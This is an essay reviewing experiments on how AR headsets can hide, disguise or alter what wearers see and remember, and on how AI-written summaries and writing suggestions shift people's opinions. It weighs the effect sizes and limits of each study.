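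No participant noticed the switch, and only one noticed the distortion that followed it. The sample was too small to prove that the switch is undetectable. If 14% of all users could spot it, there would be about a 5% chance that a sample of 20 included none of them.

Wombacher and colleagues then told the participants that a manipulation had taken place and ran the procedure again. The participants still couldn't detect the switch. Inattentional blindness in the strict sense doesn't explain this second result well, because the participants now had a reason to watch for something.

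The second run is also more troubling for autonomy. The participants had a defeater, since they knew that some of what they had seen wasn't live, but they couldn't tell which moments. A general notice about filtering would give the same kind of warning. A wearer with only that warning can take the headset off or distrust everything it shows her, but she can't tell the live view from the copy by looking harder.

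### Blocks, bins, shirts and obstacles

*Is It Real?* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) used smaller edits and tasks closer to daily life. The researchers recruited 26 people aged 20 to 38 through a university mailing list, gave them an Apple Vision Pro and told them they were evaluating apps that help with everyday tasks. Each participant built a model from blocks, tidied a desk, chose between products and walked from one table to the next. The apps did help with all four tasks, but each also contained a deception.

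| Task | What was really there | What the headset showed | Result, out of 26 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building a model | Real blocks | Three extra, virtual blocks | 22 reached for at least one that they took for real |
| Tidying a desk | A trash bin | A flower pot | 22 gave up that step |
| Tidying a desk | A water cup | A pen holder | 17 gave up that step |
| Tidying a desk | A file tray | A fruit basket | 7 gave up that step |
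| Choosing a T-shirt | Two identical shirts | "Nike" on one, "Abibas" on the other | The false logos influenced 22 |
| Choosing a notebook | Two identical notebooks | An attractive cover and an unpleasant one | The false covers influenced 23 |
| Choosing a canvas bag | Two identical bags | A positive slogan and a hostile one | The false slogans influenced 22 |
| Walking between tables | A clear path | A wet-floor sign, a folding table and a stack of boxes | 23 walked around at least one, and 3 took them for real |

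Wang and colleagues report success rates of 85% to 100%. The 100% is the share of the 26 participants who touched at least one of the virtual blocks, which set off a ten-second video advertisement when touched. Four of them did so only out of curiosity or to test the block. The other 22 were fooled, 15 of them more than once. The 85% for the desk task covers the bin alone. The file tray stopped only 27% of participants, because most spotted the virtual fruit and worked out that there was a container underneath. The experiment tested only one disguise for each of three objects, so it can't establish how well disguises work in general.

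The shopping figures also call for caution, partly because participants weren't spending their own money. The headset always put the attractive surface on the more expensive item, and the researchers counted a participant as influenced if either the choice or the reasons given for it depended on the false surface. But the two items in each pair were otherwise identical, so participants had almost nothing except the price and the false surface to mention when explaining their choice. A more informative result is that 19 of the 22 people influenced by the T-shirt logos preferred the Nike one.

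No control group did the tasks without the deceptions. Wang and colleagues consider the baselines obvious: people don't give up on a bin they can see or detour around empty space, and they pick each of two identical products about half the time. The last assumption is doubtful when one product costs more. Most people would probably take the cheaper of two identical shirts, in which case the logo had a larger effect than a comparison with 50% suggests.

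None of the participants first explained the odd events as a deliberate attack. Wang and colleagues list 16 first explanations for the advertisements: seven people thought the app had a bug, one thought the advertisements paid for a free app, one suspected a sponsor's joke, and seven correctly thought they were part of the experiment. The researchers acknowledge that the cover story may also have encouraged innocent explanations. Still, people who download a shopping app also expect it to help them, and several participants said they had never thought of mixed reality as a security risk.

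After the tasks, participants rated the shopping and walking tasks as more plausible than the other two (about 5.5 against 4.3 on a seven-point scale), less demanding and easier to use. Wang and colleagues classify only the edits in those two tasks as stealthy, and conclude that the most effective manipulations feel best and give the user no inner warning.

This fits the shopping task well, because a false logo looks like any other logo and nothing goes wrong to make a shopper question it. But the success rates of the four deceptions are too close together to rank, and most people who walked around the obstacles knew they were virtual. The ratings may also simply reflect a dislike of disruption, since advertisements kept interrupting the block builders and the disguises stopped people from finishing the desk. Even then, users could miss changes that don't annoy them, because they often start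 looking for a cause only when something does.

### Recognizing an edit and acting on it anyway

Of the 23 people who walked around an obstacle, 20 knew that it wasn't real. Wang and colleagues treat this as evidence that detecting a manipulation doesn't stop people from complying with it. Walking around the obstacle may also have been sensible. One participant said that the virtual object might be hiding a real one, which is a reasonable worry in a headset that can cover things up. If tripping were 200 times as bad as taking a few extra steps, the detour would be worth it whenever the chance of a real obstacle was above 0.5%.

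Some such behavior is harder to defend. In a 2019 experiment by Miller, Jun and colleagues, most people avoided a seat that a virtual person had occupied, even though they had taken the headset off. Some of the detours may have come from the same kind of habit, since Wang and colleagues also found signs that people stepped aside without thinking. Either way, the 20 walkers were right about what was in front of them, so whoever controlled the headset influenced where they went but not what they believed.

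The T-shirts are a clearer case of a bad influence, because a logo that isn't there is no reason to pay more for a shirt you'll wear among people without headsets. Many participants realized that the surfaces were virtual and still used them to choose. One said that even a fake pattern "provides a psychological boost". The purchase was pretend, so participants lost nothing by choosing the shirt that looked nicer. Even so, their choices show that knowing about an edit doesn't guarantee that the user can set it aside.

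Recognizing the edit misled people about the trash bin. Eleven participants could see that the flowers were virtual and concluded that the whole flower pot was too, never considering that a real object might be under it. They had good reason to doubt that a flower pot stood there, but they went further and inferred that nothing was there. A shopper could make the same mistake by correctly dismissing a virtual advertisement as fake and never wondering what is on the wall behind it.

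Earlier work had suggested that suspicion gives limited protection. *Exploring User Reactions and Mental Models Towards Perceptual Manipulation Attacks* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2023) tested 21 people using an older headset with a camera taped to its front. The participants watched a red box on a computer monitor and had to click when it turned green. When a virtual green box appeared while the real one was still red, 15 of the 21 clicked. Nobody had clicked too early in the previous round, which had no virtual boxes. The trick didn't need good graphics, as the virtual box was partly transparent and deliberately out of line with the real one.

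It is less certain that the 15 people believed the light had changed. Six participants also clicked when an extra *red* box appeared, which nobody could have read as a signal to click. Surprise probably explains some of the errors in both cases.

Cheng and colleagues also had participants count red playing cards that floated in front of the monitor. Meanwhile, a request to raise a hand appeared on the real screen, grew larger and finally blinked in different colors. Thirteen of the 21 participants reacted only after the cards had gone, including 10 of the 16 whom the researchers had told to stay aware of their surroundings. Although nothing hid the request, the cards held people's attention, which is the danger Turner sees in advertising inside the visual field.

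In interviews with 20 of the participants, 14 said that they had first taken the strange boxes and sounds for glitches. Two worked out the full purpose of the experiment, but the manipulations still affected them. Caution also slowed participants down. In the round with virtual boxes, 39% of responses were unusually slow even on turns when no virtual box appeared, compared with 6% in the round before. Cheng and colleagues didn't vary the order of the rounds. Most of their participants were young and technically trained, so they don't claim that the numbers would hold for other people.

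Carter argued that users can regain their autonomy by learning where a device goes wrong. The experiments give this some support. One of Wang's participants said that after seeing through one disguise on the desk, it was easier to work out the others. But what users learn can mislead them when the edits change from one moment to the next. One of Cheng's participants noticed that a virtual green box had appeared in time with the real one and decided that he could respond to the virtual boxes. Then a virtual red box appeared, and he clicked on it.

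In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, touch was the most reliable check, because a hand passes through a virtual block whatever the headset shows. Touch lets people check an edited view independently, but only if they think to use it. Wang and colleagues cite a virtual-reality experiment in which 20% of participants sat on a virtual chair without first checking it. Their own participants noticed differences mainly when they deliberately looked for them, and one found that suspecting everything soon became tiring. Touch is also little help in checking whether the words on a label are the ones the manufacturer printed.

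### When two people see different things

Another person can also serve as a check, provided the two can work out why they disagree. Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not seeing eye to eye*, created such disagreements at Stanford with 52 pairs of people. Partners sat across a table from each other, wearing headsets that showed a three-by-three grid of virtual cubes and spheres, each red or blue. They had a minute to memorize the grid. Then they took off the headsets, wrote down what they remembered and had five minutes to agree on a joint answer, with a $2.50 bonus if it was entirely correct.

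In the first round, both people in each pair saw the same grid. In the second, their headsets showed slightly different grids. For some pairs, two neighboring objects had swapped places in one person's view. For the others, the views differed by two such swaps.

| Measure | One swap | Two swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Answers changed during discussion, out of 18 | 2.35 | 3.13 |
| Mental effort, out of 7 | 3.79 | 4.12 |
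| Confidence in the joint answer, out of 5 | 3.58 | 2.96 |
| Willingness to submit the joint answer, out of 7 | 5.92 | 5.36 |
| How closely the two people's head movements matched (a correlation) | 0.10 | 0.05 |

These differences were statistically significant but modest. For changed answers, effort, confidence and willingness, the number of swaps accounted for roughly 5% to 8% of the variation between people. Pairs with more conflicting positions may also have changed more answers partly because they had more to change before they could agree. Every pair saw conflicting grids in the second round, so the experiment compares a small conflict with a larger one and can't isolate the effect of having a conflict at all.

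Participants with two swaps were not significantly less confident in their own memory or their partner's. They didn't trust their partner less either, although answers to the three questions on this were not very consistent with each other, and the measure could have missed a real effect. Their average trust in the technology was slightly higher than the other group's, at 5.56 against 5.13 out of 7, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

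This result is a problem if other people are supposed to help a wearer discover edits. The headsets had caused the disagreement, but participants didn't doubt them any more when the disagreement was larger. Han and colleagues compare this to video calls in which patients and clinicians treated delays on the line as a problem with turn-taking. They also mention an experiment in which polarizing glasses made one person in a group of four see a line at a different length from the others. Women in that position gave way to the majority more often, but men did not.

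People taking a memory test can easily blame the wrong cause because they know that they forget things. Two customers standing in front of the same wall would have less reason to suspect their memories, and either could walk up and touch it. But if they discussed the poster only after leaving the shop, they would be much like the Stanford pairs, each sure of what they saw and with no particular reason to think of the headset.

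## Headset experiments on removed objects, attention and memory

The participants in those experiments had not asked for the edits. But the shopper might tell her glasses to hide advertising, and other people might like to have a phone or a noisy table hidden. Hiding these things could even support autonomy if it helps people think about what they intended to.

### Hiding a phone

Earlier experiments found that people did worse on mental tests with their own phone nearby, even when it was off. Lee and Kim (2024), in *DiminishAR*, asked whether hiding the phone would help as much as taking it away. Their 60 participants all wore a see-through AR headset and switched their phones off. One group kept the phone in view on the desk and another left it outside the room. For the other two groups, the headset covered the phone with either a virtual slab colored like the desk or a virtual stack of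 books.

| Compared with a phone in plain view | Working memory | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Phone outside the room | Better (p = 0.002) | Better (p = 0.03) |
| Phone under a desk-colored slab | Better (p = 0.04) | Unclear (p = 0.07) |
| Phone under virtual books | Better (p = 0.02) | Unclear (p = 0.09) |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the phone's visibility and location had no effect. In the working-memory test, participants memorized letters while checking sums, and in the reasoning test they completed patterns. A third test, of sustained attention, showed no significant differences.

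Scores with a covered phone did not differ significantly from scores with the phone outside the room. Lee and Kim call the benefits comparable, but a study of 60 people split into four groups could easily miss a moderate difference. No group covered the phone with a real book, so covering the phone by any means may produce the benefit.

The participants also knew what the headset was hiding, and could stop thinking about the phone without believing that it had gone. Clear lenses can only add light, so Lee and Kim dimmed the room and put a white mat under the phone. The virtual covers still stood out. Participants rated them 5.9 out of 7 for noticeability and rated the phone 2.5 for visibility.

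### Removing more of the scene

In *Towards Understanding Diminished Reality*, Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2022) let people remove much more, in rooms simulated in virtual reality. In the first of two experiments, 16 people tried seven ways of making objects less conspicuous, such as blurring or shrinking them. They preferred fading an object out, with or without an outline, and liked the outline because they could see what had been removed.

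In the second experiment, 12 people chose what to hide while they built with blocks or watched a video. They altered about 30% of the objects on average, mostly by making them vanish without an outline. Some found the outlines distracting.

The apparent inconsistency probably arises because the researchers picked the objects in the first experiment, whereas participants in the second picked each object themselves and so already knew what was missing. An outline is more useful when another person or software chooses what to remove. The first group was also least comfortable with using the technology to clear a messy desk. Cheng, Yin and colleagues attribute this to participants and researchers disagreeing about what counted as clutter.

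Participants were warier of hiding other people. Six of the 12 left everyone in a simulated office unaltered, four faded or outlined some of them, and two made them vanish. One participant imagined a hidden colleague asking a question in "a disembodied voice coming out of the void". Participants were also wary of letting one person hide things from another, and 14 of the 16 in the first experiment saw a potential for abuse.

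A supermarket filter has to sort products that its user hasn't examined. *The power of seeing less* (2026) describes a prototype from Amsterdam that makes unsustainable food less conspicuous. Twenty-five people tried it in a simulated supermarket. According to a companion paper, *Designing and Refining Diminished Reality to Support Sustainable Food Choices* (2026), the effects were blurring, draining color, hiding and simulated removal, and participants' responses to them varied. The prototype directed people's attention and altered their sense of which products were there. It also made them curious and prompted moral reasoning, so fading a product may not always make people think about it less. Both papers rely on interviews, which can't establish how much the filter changed what people would buy.

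### Students who want a stricter filter

Noh, Safikhani and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Exploring Diminished Reality for Attention Support* that hiding things can give some people more control over their minds. Fifteen university students with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) kept diaries of what distracted them, then redrew pictures of a lecture hall, a library and a study room as if they could change anything with a magic wand. They described a gap between what they wanted to attend to and what caught their attention. For one student, a single distracting sight could lead to checking a phone, then scrolling, then guilt, until three hours had passed.

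Participants wanted to hide different things depending on what they still needed to know. Several wanted to see other people as blurs or silhouettes, because having company helped them keep working but seeing faces and screens made them speculate. Others wanted complete removal, since something partly hidden can be more distracting than something visible. One recalled compulsively trying to read a partly erased whiteboard. Three wanted their phone to be invisible but still alert them to notifications.

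The students wanted to set the rules before they began work and have the system enforce them. One asked for a system "stricter than I am", and another wanted a study mode that nobody could switch off for the first 15 or 20 minutes. Website blockers already work this way, but their users still know that the websites are there, and a headset could remove that reminder too.

These students said that being aware of their options set off distractions they couldn't resist, although designers usually assume that people need this awareness to choose freely. Noh and colleagues conclude that, for some people in some settings, perceiving less may help them keep control of their attention. They don't claim that this holds generally, and none of the students tried a working device. They also cite earlier research in which people wanted restrictions strict enough to override their impulses but resisted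 those restrictions once they took effect.

### Asking for an edit out loud

*ShadAR* (Mei, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that lets people wearing a Meta Quest 3 headset request changes to their view in ordinary speech, such as "Turn the book into dark mode." The language model GPT-5.2 writes a shader, a short program that recalculates the color of each pixel, and a second model finds the book in the camera video so that only the book changes. At the faster setting, the average wait was about 33 seconds, and 26 of 30 test requests produced valid code. The prototype can blur, recolor and distort objects, but it can't yet remove an object and fill in the background.

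Mei and colleagues then invited 21 researchers to a workshop, where they wrote 63 requests. A participant with red-green color blindness asked for help telling the two colors apart. ShadAR shifted reds toward pink, and this edited view was more informative for him than the original because it let him notice a green hoodie he had missed.

Seventeen of the 63 requests targeted people, including "Blur people I don't like." The room was full of people, which may have raised the number. ShadAR recognizes kinds of objects but can't track individuals, so an effect meant for one person would also apply to the next person who walked in.

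Some requests, such as "Improve my focus" and "Make me laugh," named a goal and left the edit to the model. When two groups asked to see the world as if on an LSD trip, one got neon halos and the other got a kaleidoscopic double image. A person who asks for better focus decides the filter's purpose but not what it blurs.

The company that provides the model can also block an edit. One group asked ShadAR to turn the people around them "nude color", as a joke that might ease social anxiety, and OpenAI's service refused to write the code. Mei and colleagues point out that the provider's content policy decided the outcome, rather than the wearer, the people in view or any court, and they want wearers and bystanders to share control over such edits.

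### Missing things in a crowded view

AR can also make people miss things by taking up their attention, without removing anything. Kim, Bullock and colleagues (2025), in *On the Go with AR*, had 24 adults wear see-through headsets and walk eight times through an L-shaped indoor area. On each walk they looked for 12 glowing "gems", six real lamps and six virtual copies, and pressed a button to record whether each had markings. Half the walks had only a few virtual additions. On the others, virtual surfaces covered about two thirds of the walls. On half the walks of each type, participants also had to stay inside a green ring that moved ahead at a slow walking pace.

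A virtual Godzilla, 1.9 meters tall, stood in a side passage on every walk. After each walk, Kim and colleagues asked participants whether they had seen anything noteworthy. Eight of the 24 never noticed the Godzilla. Of the 16 who did, only one first noticed it on a walk with the ring. Participants were also significantly more likely to first notice it on a walk with few virtual additions.

The denser content didn't significantly reduce the number of gems people found, and they didn't rate those walks as harder. A wearer could therefore do well at a task, feel no extra strain and still miss something as large as a person. The ring did make the walks feel harder, which gave participants some warning that it was taking up their attention.

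But Godzilla was virtual, so the experiment shows only that virtual clutter can make people miss another virtual object. Participants found real lamps more often than virtual ones at every density, and one said that a crowded virtual background made the real lamps easier to spot. The result doesn't establish that floating labels would make the shopper miss a real recall notice. Guidance that she had to follow closely might be a bigger risk, because few people first noticed Godzilla from inside the ring.

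### Remembering real things as virtual

After the last walk, Kim and colleagues gave participants a surprise memory test about six beach-themed objects along the route, three real and three virtual. Participants remembered both kinds about equally well, but they recalled some of the real objects as virtual and none of the virtual ones as real. Misremembering where an experience came from is called source confusion.

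Fernandes, Wang and Simons found a similar bias in *Remembering the physical as virtual* (2015). Their participants looked at unusual shapes on a monitor, which showed either a 3D-printed object filmed by a camera behind the screen or an AR version of it. They then saw photographs of the shapes and judged which had been physical. They were right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy rose to 73% when they could manipulate the objects, but in both cases they were biased toward answering "virtual".

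*Was it Real or Virtual?* (Bonnail, Frommel and colleagues, 2024) confirmed that people also confuse virtual reality with real life. *Using Visual Cues to Prevent Memory Confusion* (Petiot, Sauzéon and Dragicevic, 2025) reports error rates of 17% to 27% across four virtual-reality experiments. The higher rate in the monitor experiment is hard to compare with these because both versions of each shape appeared on the same screen, so they looked more alike than a real object and a virtual one usually do.

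Three of the five experiments that Petiot and colleagues review found the bias toward "virtual". One proposed explanation is that people expect memories of virtual things to be weaker, so they assume a weak memory is of something virtual.

Warnings about realistic AR tend to concern the opposite mistake, remembering something virtual as real. Petiot and colleagues imagine a man who sees a virtual coffee shop in an advertisement and knows it isn't real, but later tells a friend about it as if it were. The bias suggests that the shopper could also misremember something real. If she glimpsed a recall notice while wearing AR glasses, she might remember it a week later as a virtual advertisement and dismiss it. Palermos warned that lifelike virtual objects could make people doubt real ones in front of them, and the same doubt could extend to things they remember.

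Petiot and colleagues propose to test whether visual cues, such as a glow, translucency or an outline, help people remember which objects were virtual. They plan to show online volunteers videos of 30 common objects, with cues at subtle and obvious strengths, and to question them ten days later. The paper reports no results yet. The cues could reduce both kinds of mistake, but only if people remember the cue along with the object. They would not help with objects the headset had hidden, since the wearer would have no memory of them to label.

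### Habits and stray thoughts

AR can influence people after they take the headset off, even if they remember what was virtual. In the 2019 seat experiment by Miller and colleagues, a virtual man called Chris sat on one of two real chairs before participants chose theirs. Shashkevich reports in *New Stanford research examines how augmented reality affects people's behavior* that everyone still wearing the headset took the other chair, as did 72% of those who had removed it before choosing.

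That figure overstates the effect, because about half the participants would have picked the other chair by chance. If some people were avoiding Chris's chair and everyone else chose at random, the avoiders made up 44% of the group. They could avoid the chair without believing that anyone was sitting there, so their avoidance is evidence of a lingering habit rather than a false belief.

Objects seen in AR may also come back to mind involuntarily. In *The Effect of Augmented Reality on Involuntary Autobiographical Memory*, Petiot, Sauzéon and Dragicevic (2025) had 33 people walk along a corridor with a phone and look at a virtual object at each of 16 stops. The phone showed half the objects as if they stood in the corridor and half against a plain gray background. Participants then walked the route again without the objects, counting beeps and reporting any stray thoughts. The objects they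 had seen in AR came to mind about twice as often as the others.

Thirty of the participants kept a diary for the next four days, and the researchers found no measurable difference in the diaries. Seventeen of the 30 recorded no such memories, so the diaries could have missed a real effect. A second experiment gave similar results.

Petiot and colleagues worry about advertisers. Someone who has seen a virtual lamp beside their bed might think of it whenever they lie down. People need some control over what they think about to govern their own inquiry, and they have little control over unbidden memories like this one, even though such memories aren't false beliefs. The evidence so far comes from phones, not headsets, and supports a modest and probably brief effect.

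### Whether choosing a filter makes it autonomous

The students with ADHD have a good argument for filtering. People who govern their own inquiry decide what to attend to. If certain sights distract a student against her will, hiding them gives her back control of her attention. Some of the students already sit at the front of lecture halls so they can't see other people's screens, and a headset could hide those screens from any seat.

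The objection is that users can't judge what they no longer see. After a month without posters, the shopper will probably be pleased with her advertising filter, but she would be just as pleased if it had also hidden the recall notice.

This objection is weak when the filter hides a phone, because the owner knows what is under the virtual books. It is much stronger against a rule such as "hide all advertising", which covers posters the shopper has never seen. If she asks only for better focus, she hasn't even chosen the rule. Several students wanted the filter to lift in an emergency, but that exception doesn't remove the difficulty, because the software would have to recognize the emergency. One student pointed out that a wearer would be "a perfect victim" for anyone who realized the wearer couldn't see them.

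Defenders of filters can reply that people miss things without filters too. A student absorbed in a classmate's screen misses the lecture, and a third of the walkers missed Godzilla although nothing had erased it. It is fairer to compare what people notice with a filter to what they would have noticed without one. By that standard, a filter could leave a distractible student better informed about the things she cares about.

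That reply is persuasive about attention, but a distracted student can look again and see what she missed. She can't do that if her headset has erased the object, just as looking harder didn't help the people in SwitchAR detect the copied room. A study mode that ends after 20 minutes therefore restricts its user less than a permanent filter does, because she can soon look for herself again.

Random spot checks of a permanent filter would probably miss rare but important items. Suppose the glasses hide 1,000 different posters in a year, two of which are recall notices. If the shopper looked through 20 of them at random, she would have about a 4% chance of finding a notice. She would do better to search the hidden posters for the things she would most regret missing, but this works only if the glasses keep a record and she thinks of recall notices before she needs one.

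## Experiments on how AI summaries change opinions

Unlike a headset that hides a poster from every angle, an AI summary usually leaves its sources a click away or further down the same page, so readers can in principle check it. Researchers have measured how much summaries still change people's opinions, sometimes with the sources in full view.

### A one-sided summary on a balanced page

In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 American adults a mock search page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page listed four results about benefits, four about harms and four neutral ones, in random order. A control group of 396 saw only the results. Everyone else also saw a 100-word summary of the results by OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the researchers had told to emphasize either the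 benefits or the harms. The summary appeared at the top or in the middle of the page.

Participants then rated the practice, such as drinking raw milk, on six-point scales from bad to good, harmful to beneficial and foolish to wise. The average rating was 3.43 in the control group, 3.81 after a benefit summary and 3.05 after a harm summary. They also said how likely they were to engage in the practice themselves and whether they supported a related policy.

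| Outcome | Benefit summary against none (d) | Harm summary against none (d) | Did placement matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude | 0.25 | −0.27 | Yes |
| Intention | 0.09 (not significant) | −0.21 | No significant effect |
| Policy support | 0.04 (not significant) | −0.23 | No significant effect |

Cohen's d is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals differ. Attitudes in this experiment had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, so a shift of 0.375 points gives a d of 0.25. If the scores follow a bell curve, this shift would take someone from the middle of the control group to about the 60th percentile. The average would also shift by 0.375 points if three in eight people moved up one point and the rest did not move. The gap between people who saw opposite summaries was twice as large, at about half a standard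 deviation.

Only the harm summaries significantly changed intentions and policy support. But the effects of the two kinds of summary did not differ significantly in size, so this is weak evidence that warnings persuade better than praise. The policy result is also slightly puzzling, because Xu and colleagues describe the question as measuring support for restrictions, which a harm summary should increase, yet the scores fell. They count the fall as movement toward the summary, so they presumably reversed the scale.

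Summaries at the top of the page changed attitudes more than summaries in the middle. This fits anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to the first information people receive. The difference was small (d = 0.10 for benefit summaries and 0.17 for harm summaries), and summaries in the middle still shifted attitudes. Moving summaries down the page would probably weaken their influence without removing it.

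About a fifth of participants gave the wrong answer when asked whether their page had included an AI summary. The label was in small print, and some people may have read the summary without realizing what it was. The results were much the same without these participants.

### Who moves most

Benefit summaries changed attitudes more among people who knew less about the topic and among those who trusted AI more. They did not significantly change attitudes among participants who rated their trust below about 3.4 out of 6. Harm summaries changed attitudes about equally regardless of trust or familiarity with the topic, but they had a stronger effect on intentions and policy support among people who trusted AI more.

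The finding about trust is hard to interpret because Xu and colleagues asked about it after participants had seen the page, so a convincing summary may have raised their trust in AI rather than the reverse. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) reports the opposite pattern in an experiment on ranked-choice voting, in which voters list candidates in order of preference. Biased AI search results strongly affected attitudes toward this voting system, but they had less effect on people who already trusted AI.

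The two experiments had more consistent results on familiarity with the topic, since people who already knew about ranked-choice voting were also harder to influence. People who know little about a topic have little to weigh against a summary, and unfortunately they also have the most reason to look the topic up.

### Accurate summaries with a slant

A summary can be slanted even when nobody asks for a slant. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) had 1,912 Americans read about the Seattle general strike of 1919, when 65,000 workers stopped work, and a 1968 campaign by student groups called the Third World Liberation Front to get universities to teach the histories and cultures of students of color.

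Some participants read text from Wikipedia. Others read a default summary by GPT-4o, which the researchers had told only to act as a historian and teacher. The rest read a summary by a model that the researchers had primed with liberal or conservative answers to survey questions. Participants then gave their opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal), with 3 as moderate.

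| Text | Average opinion | Effect compared with Wikipedia (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative GPT-4o summary | 3.36 | −0.13 |
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | |
| Default GPT-4o summary | 3.57 | 0.14 |
| Liberal GPT-4o summary | 3.67 | 0.28 |

All three differences from Wikipedia were statistically significant, and the AI summaries were factually accurate. The default summary matters most for everyday use, but its effect was small, equivalent to one reader in ten moving by one point. Shu and colleagues describe it as a shift from a moderate stance toward a somewhat liberal one. This makes the effect seem larger than it was, because the description rests only on the two averages falling on either side of 3.5.

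The liberal summary moved liberals, moderates and conservatives by about 0.2 points each. The conservative summary had a significant effect only on conservatives. The default summary had no significant effect on any of the three groups when analyzed separately, perhaps because small effects are harder to detect in smaller groups. Two events are a narrow basis for a claim about AI and history, although GPT-4o also gave a liberal framing to a range of similar events when the researchers tried them.

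People also learned more from the AI summaries. *Generating the Past* (Karell, Shu and colleagues, 2025) tested factual recall with the same events and the same four kinds of text, apparently in the same experiment. Readers of the default summary answered more questions correctly than readers of Wikipedia (d = 0.48), a difference large enough to move the median Wikipedia reader to about the 68th percentile. Readers of both politically slanted summaries also outscored Wikipedia readers, and telling readers that AI had written the text did not reduce their recall.

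An earlier experiment with 193 people found an effect of the same size when comparing the AI summary with a blog post by experts. That comparison favored the AI because the researchers had included the quiz questions and answers in its instructions. In the larger experiment, they chose questions that every text answered. Karell and colleagues suspect the AI summaries had this effect because they were easier to read, with shorter sentences. They tested people right after reading, so the advantage may not last.

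Judged by quiz scores alone, the liberal and conservative summaries would therefore have ranked above Wikipedia, even though they pulled readers' opinions in opposite directions. Knowing more facts did not stop readers from being influenced by how those facts were framed.

A slant does not always change opinions. In one experiment in *Lost Before Translation* (2026), participants read arguments about whether a university should host a controversial speaker, either in the original or after AI systems had repeatedly retold them. Participants rated the retold version much less fair to both sides, at 4.46 out of 7 against 6.46 for the original, and it made safety concerns seem more important. But support for hosting the speaker was almost the same, at 4.71 against 4.84. Readers may discount a slant they notice, so the less obvious slant of an ordinary summary could be more of a concern.

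### Reading the reviews as well

*First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested how much it helps shoppers to read customer reviews after an AI summary, using a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags from Amazon. The 278 participants imagined buying each product for a friend. They rated it on a five-point scale after reading the description, again after reading either an AI summary or four customer reviews, and again after reading the other.

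The researchers took Amazon's real summaries and reversed the judgments in them to make matching positive and negative versions. For example, a camera's autofocus was fast in one version and slow in the other. The reviews were real, but each set was either all favorable or all unfavorable, like the four the shopper's glasses picked out in the kettle example. The summary and reviews sometimes agreed and sometimes conflicted.

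On average, a summary moved people's opinion of a product 0.64 points in the summary's direction, although about half the time people didn't change their rating. Negative summaries had more effect than positive ones. A summary shifted opinions by an estimated 0.9 points when people read it before the reviews and 0.4 when they read it afterward. Reviews had about the same effect in either order, and when a summary and the reviews conflicted, people moved more toward the reviews.

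Real reviews can largely correct a misleading summary, which is encouraging for people who read them. But the experiment showed every participant the reviews. On a real page, the summary usually comes first, and people who see one are less likely to click through to its sources. Participants also consistently rated the reviews as more helpful than the summary, even when the summary had influenced them more, so shoppers who think they rely mainly on reviews may be wrong.

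Replacing reviews with a summary can have a larger effect. UC San Diego's *How much does chatbot bias influence users* describes an experiment in which 70 people read either original product reviews or AI summaries of them. Those who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the originals. The researchers chose examples in which the summary drastically changed the framing, for instance from negative to positive, so the 32-point gap reflects the effect of bad summaries rather than typical ones.

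### Summaries of what other people think

Summaries of online discussions also influence people by telling them what everyone else thinks. *Narratives and Perspectives* (Govers, Sew et al., 2026) compared two kinds of summary in an experiment with 144 participants and simulated discussion threads. One gave the percentages of commenters who agreed and disagreed, and the other described the discussion in prose.

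The percentages made people conform to the majority more than the comments alone did. Some of this conformity could be reasonable, since the number of people who hold a view can be evidence for it. But commenters on a thread are seldom representative, and they often copy one another. A precise figure such as 80% may make their agreement seem like stronger evidence than it is.

The prose summaries made polarized threads seem more balanced than they were, and people who read them changed their opinions less. An experiment that measured only whether readers moved toward a summary's position would miss this effect. The effect resembles the case of Claire, whose feed could keep her from revising a racist belief without giving her a new belief. Depending on the thread, false balance could protect readers from a mob or keep them from seeing that one side has much better arguments.

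Summaries can also affect what people write. Heseltine, Bail and colleagues (2026), in *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement*, ran two experiments on simulated social media. With AI summaries, people wrote better comments but participated less, and their comments became closer in meaning to the summaries. A person can adopt a summary's terms but not its conclusion, and those terms may still determine which questions she thinks to ask.

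### Suggestions that people turn down

Williams-Ceci, Naaman and colleagues tested the influence of biased AI writing suggestions in two experiments with over 2,500 people, published in *Science Advances* in 2026. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, participants wrote short essays on questions such as whether the death penalty should be illegal, some with an AI assistant that the researchers had biased toward one side. When a participant typed "In my view," the assistant might offer to finish the sentence with a claim that the death penalty violates the Eighth Amendment.

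Participants who had the assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position, on a five-point scale, than those who wrote without it. This included people who accepted none of its suggestions. Yet about three quarters of those with an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced."

Warning people about the bias didn't reduce the shift, and neither did debriefing them afterward. But *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a general warning helped people resist a chatbot that was trying to change their political views. People may recognize persuasion more easily when a chatbot argues with them than when a program finishes their sentences.

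These experiments tested writing suggestions rather than summaries, and writing an essay is more active than reading a search page. But some participants rejected every suggestion and still moved toward the assistant's view, perhaps because they had to read and consider each suggestion to turn it down. Being able to reject what an AI system offers may therefore not be enough to preserve people's autonomy. AI assistants can also affect the beliefs of people who read what users write. The Oxford Internet Institute reports that AI writing and editing tools systematically shifted the opinions expressed in users' posts on contested topics, so readers may be responding to opinions that the writer didn't quite hold.

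### Time, queries and stakes

Nearly all of these experiments measured opinions within minutes. The best evidence on how long such effects last comes from studies where a model argues with people rather than summarizing for them. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the effect of talking with a persuasive AI fell from 12.9 percentage points right after the conversation to 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months. If the effects of summaries fade at the same rate, the 0.375-point shift on the search pages would shrink to roughly 0.05 points.

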